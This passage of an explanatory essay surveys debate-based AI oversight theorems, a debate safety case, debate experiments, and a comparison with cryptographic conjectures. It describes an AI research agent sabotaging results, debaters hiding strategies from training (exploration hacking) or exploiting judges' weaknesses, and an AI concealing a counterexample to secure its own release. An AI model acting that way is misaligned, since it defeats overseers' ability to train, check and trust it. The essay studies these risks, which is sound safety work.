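*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob picks one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a contract has 10,000 clauses, Alice has to justify all of them, but a person reads just one of her justifications.

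The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both do little work. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol achieves this through cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that don't see each other's answers.

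The theorem needs two debaters because it treats people's judgements as a "black box", meaning that no one knows a formula for them. Theorists have powerful methods for checking the work of a single untrusted prover, but the main theorems behind those methods can fail when a computation consults a black box.

People also disagree, so a second version of the theorem treats their answers as random. In one example, an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say the study has such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

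Many small errors in such predictions could add up, so this version assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most K × δ. For a fixed K, the number of human judgements is constant, but it grows as K² and can be large. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 × d² × ln 100 answers, where d = 150K, which is about 20 million answers even for K = 1. Better constants may be possible, and the version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones.

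The main limitation is that the theorems apply only to conclusions a person could have verified by reading every step of a written argument. A powerful AI may reach correct conclusions for which no such argument of manageable length exists.

### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets the debaters focus on part of an argument, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

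1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original question. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice bet on, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
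4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.
5. After d levels, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can reply that exactly one does and that each is equally likely, which still implies that x isn't prime. Whichever interval Alice picks, his figure of 10 per cent is probably only 10 percentage points from the truth, and after another split only one point, so Alice can't win much by betting against him.

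But Bob can use the same reply against a true argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, and they are, Bob can still insist that one is false and give each a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. He can therefore be completely wrong about the conclusion with only a small error on each subclaim.

The theorem therefore assumes that Alice's argument is stable. Take any probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims in which each answer, considered separately, is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if, for every such distribution and every ε > 0,

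probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

This has to be true at every point the debate might reach. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, the largest possible value. Arguments from many pieces of evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. Overturning two of the eight is enough to remove the majority. If an error always overturns two of them at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ = 4.

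Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct this definition. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition. UK AISI had already asked, in its list of open problems, whether the older definition was the right one.

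The theorem guarantees that if Alice can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about her share of right answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. A true argument may therefore lose if it is unstable, which can make debate useless for some questions, but instability doesn't let a false argument win on average.

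If training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Bob responds well to Alice's strategy, Alice is therefore right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions. A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy corresponds to ε = 0.01. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the assumptions about Alice's arguments can then fail on at most about 1 question in 410,000, which is a very strict condition for such a modest guarantee. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, such as an initial restatement of the problem that invalidates the rest of the argument if it is wrong.

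Bob may also need an enormous amount of computation. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound is q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and η = ε/ρ^(d+1). For 12 subclaims at each level and a 1,000-bit question, this comes to about 3 × 10^27 operations, although the complete tree of subclaims has only about 250,000 endpoints. As debates get deeper, the bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d) and the tree as 12^d. The bound would eventually fall below the computation needed for the complete tree only if ρ² were less than q, which is not the case for these values. The reduction in training is clearer, because useful feedback arrives after about 4^5 = 1,024 debates, instead of the 250,000 needed if Bob picks subclaims at random.

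The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. It constructs him with a procedure that repeatedly compares his probabilities with the truth, and obtaining the truth takes exponential computation.

### What a safety case would still have to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as reporting false results.

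The argument works only if the judge makes no large systematic errors. Random mistakes average out during training, but if judges usually accept a certain fallacy, the debaters learn to use it, and more training makes this worse. Since people can't judge every training debate, a model has to imitate them, so the developer must limit both the people's errors and the errors the model makes in imitating them. Some deceptions might get past even a careful judge. For example, Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice.

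Training also has to reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. In the example with ρ = 4 and five levels, an approximate equilibrium is one in which neither debater could gain more than about 1/410,000 of a unit of reward by changing strategy. Strong play can be far from perfect play, even in Go, which Irving and colleagues use as an analogy for debate. Go programs trained against themselves became far better than any human, yet in 2023 a strong amateur beat a leading one in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that another program had discovered.

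A debater might prevent training from improving it by avoiding certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. Bob might, for instance, never use a counterargument that he wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their suggestions is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward falls, the debaters weren't at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that they were, although Bob may still be avoiding some strategies.

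After deployment, the agent will meet new situations and may behave differently because it knows that training is over. The sketch deals with this by never ending the training. Every k decisions, the developer holds debates about what the agent has done and updates it. If one bad decision costs at most L, the total loss over T decisions is of the order of

L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T,

where ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. The second term grows in proportion to time, so the agent keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do much harm.

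They assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible and argue that successful sabotage would take many of them. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1 per cent are bad, it has only ten with which to attempt sabotage. But an average rate of 1 per cent over many runs also allows one run in a hundred in which every action is bad. The developer therefore needs a limit on bad actions in each run, which has to come from the continued training and further debates about the finished paper.

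Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, though they hope research can improve it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises AI safety cases because they have mostly tried to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in safety-critical industries instead use safety cases to identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

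Solving some of the problems on UK AISI's list would remove assumptions. UK AISI asks for a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, and one that lets the estimator block questions on which people are likely to be biased. It also suggests looking for ways to make unstable arguments stable, as error correction makes unreliable computers reliable.

### What the experiments test

In the first debate experiments, Irving and colleagues had two agents argue about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

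Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on debate between language models in 2024. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story, which they could quote from but the judge couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

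Some of these gains came simply from showing the judge passages from the story. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. It still tended to beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out that the consultant in such experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

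Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Their judges saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

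Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

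Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. This supports using critics, but the theorems are about the exchange that follows, in which the debaters narrow a dispute to one checkable step. Elasky and colleagues didn't study whether rebuttals help in training, and they say their experiment doesn't test the safety case's assumptions about convergence, exploration or obfuscated arguments.

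Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used people as judges in part of an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experiment had 507 human participants in all and covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no improvement. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so these judges would still provide a very noisy training signal. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

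Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Adding judges doesn't remove an error they all share, and a developer would need model judges for most of the training.

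These experiments test whether a debate helps a judge, mostly using models not trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* trained models to debate through self-play and found that judges became more accurate. Carro and colleagues also describe two training experiments from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on AI feedback.

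Training of this kind begins to test the assumptions about equilibrium and the judge's errors. None of the experiments measures the stability of the arguments, rules out exploration hacking or follows an agent that continues to train after deployment. Obfuscation would be easier to study, because experimenters could choose the primes in the factoring example and so know where the flaw is when the debaters don't. They could then see whether Alice learns to exploit the flaw during training or Bob learns to answer with sensible probabilities.

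### Debate's assumptions and cryptographic ones

Debate's assumptions are harder to test than the conjecture that factoring is hard. Stability has an exact definition, and a researcher who knows the right answers can test whether a given argument is stable, but the theorem requires nearly all of a future system's arguments to be stable. Finding a better strategy for either debater would refute a claim that training had reached an equilibrium. Researchers have not agreed on how to state an exploration guarantee mathematically. Judges' errors are easiest to measure on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Cryptography may be able to replace part of the protocol. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* studies ways to check a single prover whose work relies on human judgement, and connects them with cryptographic research on provers with limited computing power.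 With only one prover, a developer wouldn't have to train two opponents to an equilibrium, but the human judgements would still need to be right.

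## How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Conjectures about AI are usually compared with the conjecture that factoring large numbers is hard, which is cryptography's best case. A fair comparison must also include other cryptographic conjectures that failed suddenly after more than ten years of study, and the continuing disagreement among cryptographers about how much a security proof is worth even when its conjecture is true.

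### Conjectures that held and conjectures that fell

In 1977 the inventors of RSA issued a 129-digit number as a challenge and estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in eight months, finishing in 1994. The estimate was far too high, but the conjecture that factoring becomes infeasible for long enough numbers was not refuted, and RSA users moved to longer numbers. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit (250-digit) number. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Regenscheid (2026) rates 3,072-bit RSA keys at 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, meaning the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. By the usual formula for the fastest known method, factoring a number of that length takes about 10^18 times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one.

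The conjecture that factoring is hard fails for quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST has been running a public competition to find replacements for RSA. Two of the candidates were broken in 2022.

One was SIKE, which relied on the difficulty of finding a special kind of map between two elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying protocol in 2011, and SIKE advanced to the competition's fourth round on 5 July 2022. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* described a program that recovers the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The best earlier general attack would have taken about 2^108 steps, according to a formula in the same paper.

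Their attack uses extra points on the curves that the two parties must publish for the protocol to work. SIKE's security therefore depended on the difficulty of finding maps between curves with these points as hints. This problem is easier than the general one and was tailored to the scheme by its designers, which would have counted against it under Naor's criteria. Anyone who found an attack could easily have demonstrated it in public, but 11 years of study hadn't produced one. The attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in work unrelated to cryptography.

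The other candidate was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that had reached the final round. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens recovered the secret key for the scheme's smallest parameters in 53 hours on average. Hardly anyone had deployed either scheme, so the failures did little damage.

Announced attacks can also be wrong. Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Aaronson's *That IACR preprint* (2024) explained that earlier efficient methods achieved only factors exponential in n, though Chen's algorithm wouldn't quite have broken the main lattice-based systems. Chen withdrew the claim after nine days. The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) quotes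 his note about a bug in step 9, "which I don't know how to fix".

A more recent attack on lattices has held up so far. Most of NIST's new standards use "module" lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes the keys smaller. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its unreleased models, that solves some module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones at the sizes in use. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest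 standard versions.

A conjecture about how fast the difficulty grows has failed, but the systems that relied on it are still secure as far as anyone knows. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each block of algebraic structure, whereas the standards keep the block size fixed and add more blocks. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind one of the standards, which noted that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure. That was true, but it was weak evidence about undiscovered attacks. Barak had worried about exactly this kind of structure. Other results that Anthropic released at the same time strengthen the case for lattices without such structure.

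IT-Administrator also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. Theorists have assumed it in many proofs, so the refutation, if correct, matters more than the lattice result.

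NIST has kept its post-quantum standards. Two of the three it published in 2024, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use module lattices, and the third uses hash functions. A fourth, also lattice-based, was still in development in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page the agency keeps up to date. SecurityWeek reported that NIST expected to finish another, HQC, in 2027. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December 2026 NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and promised to retire the older, quantum-vulnerable ones faster.

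### The argument over "provable security"

In 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who work on cryptography, started a long quarrel by publishing *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They doubted that anyone reads most security proofs carefully. Their main example was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a proof of its security in 1994, and Mastercard and Visa adopted the method for a payment standard. Seven years after the proof was published, Victor Shoup pointed out that it was flawed. Other cryptographers then found a valid security proof for OAEP with RSA.

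*The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) describes how XCB, a method of encrypting disks, was broken despite two published security proofs. A refereed 2007 paper claimed to prove that any attack on XCB could be turned into an attack on the AES cipher, and XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper found a flaw that affected disk blocks of unusual lengths and offered a new proof for blocks of normal length. In October 2024, two independent papers broke XCB for normal lengths as well, and one of them identified a fatal error that both proofs shared.

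Nobody knows how common such errors are. Bernstein cites Leslie Lamport's tally of 84 public reviews by the mathematician George Bergman, who found serious errors in 28 of the papers, including 11 in which a claimed theorem was false. In almost every area of mathematics, fewer than 1 per cent of papers receive a published correction. Bernstein warns that reviews by one careful mathematician in one branch of algebra are weak evidence about security proofs, but he finds no better evidence for the claim that errors are rare.

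Koblitz and Menezes also objected to loose reductions. In a later paper, they examined a random-number generator with commonly recommended settings and found that its security theorem covered only attackers with negative computing time. And they complained that the models in many proofs leave out things real attackers exploit.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied heatedly that an attacker deliberately pushes a system into states its designer didn't foresee, so the designer's intuition is least reliable where it matters most. He argued that errors in proofs call for more careful proofs, and that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often. He agreed that the looseness of a reduction deserves attention, and blamed its neglect on the convention of counting every polynomial running time as efficient.

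Goldreich also defended deriving complicated claims from simple assumptions. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs exist for hard problems if one-way functions exist, and most people find it easy to believe that some processes are hard to reverse, so the reduction gives them a reason to believe that the proofs exist. Without it, Goldreich knew of no intuitive reason to think so, and an uninformed guess would be that they don't.

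One of Goldreich's complaints applies to the proposal to model practical learners on ones proved safe. Koblitz and Menezes sometimes argued that if a proof covers one scheme, a slightly simpler scheme is probably secure too. Goldreich answered that people know only through the proof that the first scheme is secure, so they can't tell whether a change that breaks the proof is harmless. Superficial similarity is a poor guide, since factoring whole numbers seems infeasible while factoring polynomials is easy. He didn't mind anyone conjecturing that the simpler scheme is secure, as long as they didn't offer the other scheme's proof as the reason. By that standard, the safety of a neural network modelled on Cohen's cautious imitator is a new conjecture that needs its own record of attempts to refute it.

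The random oracle model is the best example of cryptographers being less strict than Goldreich. A hash function scrambles any message into a short string by a fixed public rule. Cryptographers write many proofs about practical encryption and signatures as if this rule were a truly random function, which everyone can consult but nobody can describe. Engineers then use an ordinary hash function and hope that the difference doesn't matter.

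In 1998 Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi designed a signature scheme that is secure with a random function but insecure with any real hash function. Roughly, the signer checks whether the message is a program that predicts the message's own hash, and reveals the secret key if it is. No short program can predict a random function, but a real hash function's own code is a short program that predicts its output, so an attacker can get the key by submitting that code as the message.

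Nobody would build such a scheme for use. Goldreich thinks that contrived examples make a conceptual flaw easier to see, and that attacks that look contrived now may become practical later. He wants cryptographers to stop treating the model as evidence of security, though he accepts it as a check that a design isn't obviously broken. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov came closer to a practical counterexample by showing how to prove false statements in a realistic proof system, but only about specially constructed programs. Even so, after about 30 years of use, nobody has publicly broken a widely used signature or encryption scheme simply because it used a real hash function in place of a random one.

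This is encouraging for people who want to learn from idealised algorithms, because guarantees about an ideal have guided cryptographic practice well for decades, under constant attack. But the engineers replaced only one component, using a substitute that other experts had spent years trying to tell apart from the ideal. Replacing exact Bayesian reasoning with a few neural networks changes nearly everything the safety proof refers to.

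### Where learners differ from ciphers

Cryptographers can choose which hard problem to rely on, so if factoring turns out to be easy, they can use lattices. A learning algorithm has to deal with the world as it is, which may be too hard to learn. Developers do have some choice, since they decide on the training data, the network and the tasks. They could confine a system to settings where the conjecture is most plausible, as Buhl and colleagues confine their research agent to an offline data centre. But every such restriction makes the system less useful, whereas switching to a different hard problem doesn't make encryption less useful to a bank.

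A cryptographer can also gain a large safety margin for relatively little extra work. Moving from 829-bit to 3,072-bit RSA keys multiplies the work of signing by about 50 with ordinary arithmetic, and the work of the best known attack by about 10^18. The theorems about learning offer no comparable advantage. In the bound for a finite class of rules, reducing the error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many examples, and Plaut's bound is far more demanding when states have many dimensions.

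Combining safeguards might provide a safety margin with fewer resources, if they fail independently. Cryptographers do something similar with hybrids, which CIRG recommends. These combine schemes from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. Two monitors built from similar language models have much more in common than a lattice scheme and an elliptic-curve scheme, so the claim that they fail independently would be another conjecture.

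Definitions are a bigger difficulty. Goldreich thinks cryptography changed in the 1980s more because people began to define carefully what they wanted to prove than because they began to prove things. Some earlier texts called encryption secure if an attacker couldn't work out the secret key, but a cipher that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this definition. Other people required that an attacker be unable to recover the whole message, which allows a scheme to encrypt only the second half. The definition cryptographers settled on requires that an attacker learn practically nothing more from the real system than from an imaginary channel that nobody else can listen to.

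Alignment has no accepted definition of this kind, but a few theorems about learners already have the right form. For example, the theorem about Cohen's cautious imitator compares it with the person it imitates, who serves as the ideal, as the private channel does in cryptography. Unlike a private channel, though, a person is imperfect. Nobody has proposed an ideal that everyone would accept for a system meant to do things no person can.

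Cryptography can also be used to prove limits on safety measures. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient external filter can reliably block harmful prompts or outputs.

A broken cipher is harder to replace than people often suggest when they contrast it with a powerful AI, where a failed assumption may leave no second chance. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method exists, and Biometric Update points out that people cannot get a new face or fingerprint after a leak. Replacing public-key cryptography also takes years. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST plans to do this, and a US executive order sets deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for just the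 government's most important systems.

Cryptographers benefit most from being able to refute an assumption before anyone is harmed. Castryck and Decru's attack needed only a public key and an hour of computing. AI researchers could likewise refute a conjecture meant to hold for networks of every size by finding a counterexample in a small, harmless one. They would have no such early warning if the conjecture failed only in systems clever enough to notice they were being tested.

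Conjectures about learning have also been tested less than the assumption that factoring is hard. Number theorists, spies and thieves have all had reasons to look for faster ways to factor, and they have had the same precisely stated problem to work on for several decades. The computational no-coincidence principle dates from 2025, and few people have tried to refute it. Laboratories train networks every day and could come across evidence against a conjecture about training, but hardly anyone is looking for it. Time alone wouldn't be enough either, since Rainbow lasted 17 years before it was broken. Fewer specialists worked on SIKE and Rainbow than on factoring, and the mathematics that broke SIKE had already been published.

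*A perspective on AI safety* gives a partial answer by treating the present assumptions as temporary. As theory improves, researchers might replace them with more basic and better-supported ones while keeping the same method. Cryptographers have long accepted a similar situation with AES, whose security they can't derive from anything simpler.

The table compares two cryptographic conjectures with the main ones proposed for AI, using the criteria for a good assumption and how much scrutiny each has received so far.

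| Conjecture | Exact statement? | Cheap public refutation? | Simpler than the system? | Scrutiny so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard (ordinary computers) | Yes | Yes, publish the factors | Yes | Heavy, since the 1970s |
| Module-lattice problems are hard | Yes | Yes, for a given size | Yes | Heavy; weakened for large sizes in 2026 |
| Computational no-coincidence | Yes | No, must rule out every verifier | Yes | Light, since 2025 |
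| Matching sampling | No, "mechanistic" is undefined | Only in agreed cases | Partly | Light, mostly one organisation |
| Frugal universal prior | No | Only for a specific prior | Yes | Light, mostly one group |
| Training finds networks with short descriptions | Not until someone fixes the method, data and length | No, a short description may exist unnoticed | Partly | Much related work, little on an exact version |
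| Debaters' true arguments are stable | Yes, for a given argument | Only where the answer is known | No, it concerns the system's own arguments | Light; definition corrected in 2026 |

None of the AI conjectures is both exactly stated and easy to refute publicly if false. This matters more than how new they are, because evidence from attacks on a vague conjecture doesn't accumulate. If an experiment goes against the conjecture, its supporters can say they meant something slightly different.

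### Whether AI can supply the missing scrutiny

AI systems have begun to attack cryptographic conjectures faster than people can. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate in a competition for signature schemes, and another on a weakened version of AES. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK attack took the model about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small test version, from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of 67 million. For HAWK-512 the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108 steps, which is still far too many to carry out. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from the competition.

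Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, welcomes such attacks. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), he says that having the best AI models try to break cryptography is the only thing that would make people trust it more. Because of the November results, Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Anthropic also tried to extend its attack to the schemes in use and failed.

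AI could attack conjectures about networks in the same way, and it already produces a lot of mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Unchecked proofs are a weak foundation for a safety argument. Suppose a third of them contain serious errors, as in the papers Bergman reviewed, and the errors are independent. If an argument used five such proofs, all five would be free of serious errors only about 13 per cent of the time. Matthew Green warns on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than real ones, so AI may increase the need for human attention.

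A Lean proof establishes that the reasoning is valid, but not that the theorem is the right one to prove. Green makes this point about attacks on ciphers, and it applies with more force to alignment. Lean would accept a proof that no attacker can recover the key of a cipher that leaves every message unencrypted, because the output doesn't depend on the key. A valid proof that a model never causes a "catastrophe" would be no more reassuring if the term were defined as poorly.

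Refutations are easier to use. Anyone could run the HAWK attack on a fresh key and see whether it worked, so nobody had to trust the model that found it. AI is therefore probably best used here to look for counterexamples, such as a trained network whose rare failures an estimator misses. Whoever publishes the network can also publish the inputs on which it fails, so that others can check them.

A failure to find a counterexample is harder to interpret, because the AI may not have been good enough to find one, or may have hidden one, for instance because its own release depends on the conjecture. Researchers could test the AI's ability by including false conjectures that they already know how to refute. If the AI refutes 90 out of 100 of these, a false conjecture of similar difficulty has about a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who thought a new conjecture had a 50 per cent chance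 of being true would then raise that to about 91 per cent if it survived. But planted errors may well be easier to find than real ones, and an attack can depend on an idea that nobody thought relevant, as happened with Kani's theorem.

The comparison depends mainly on whether people can ever trust a conjecture about trained networks as they trust the conjecture that factoring is hard. A public challenge would be a good test. For example, the first premise of the conditional theorem based on the Alignment Research Center's plan is that an estimator almost never greatly underestimates the probability of a catastrophe. Supporters of this premise would specify the estimator, the training methods it covers and the permitted error, and offer a prize. Challengers would use any of those methods to train networks with rare failures, then submit the weights, the training record and a rule that generates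 the failing inputs. Judges could check a submission by running the network on those inputs and calculating how often such inputs occur.

If the premise survived several years of attack by people and AI systems, on larger and larger networks and with its wording unchanged, it would start to have a record like that of the assumption that factoring is hard. If it failed whenever the networks grew, or survived only because its supporters kept excluding the latest counterexample, that would be strong evidence that the comparison with cryptography fails where the safety argument depends on it. Even if the premise had a good record, researchers would still have to define catastrophe and make the reduction tight enough to give a useful figure for a real model.
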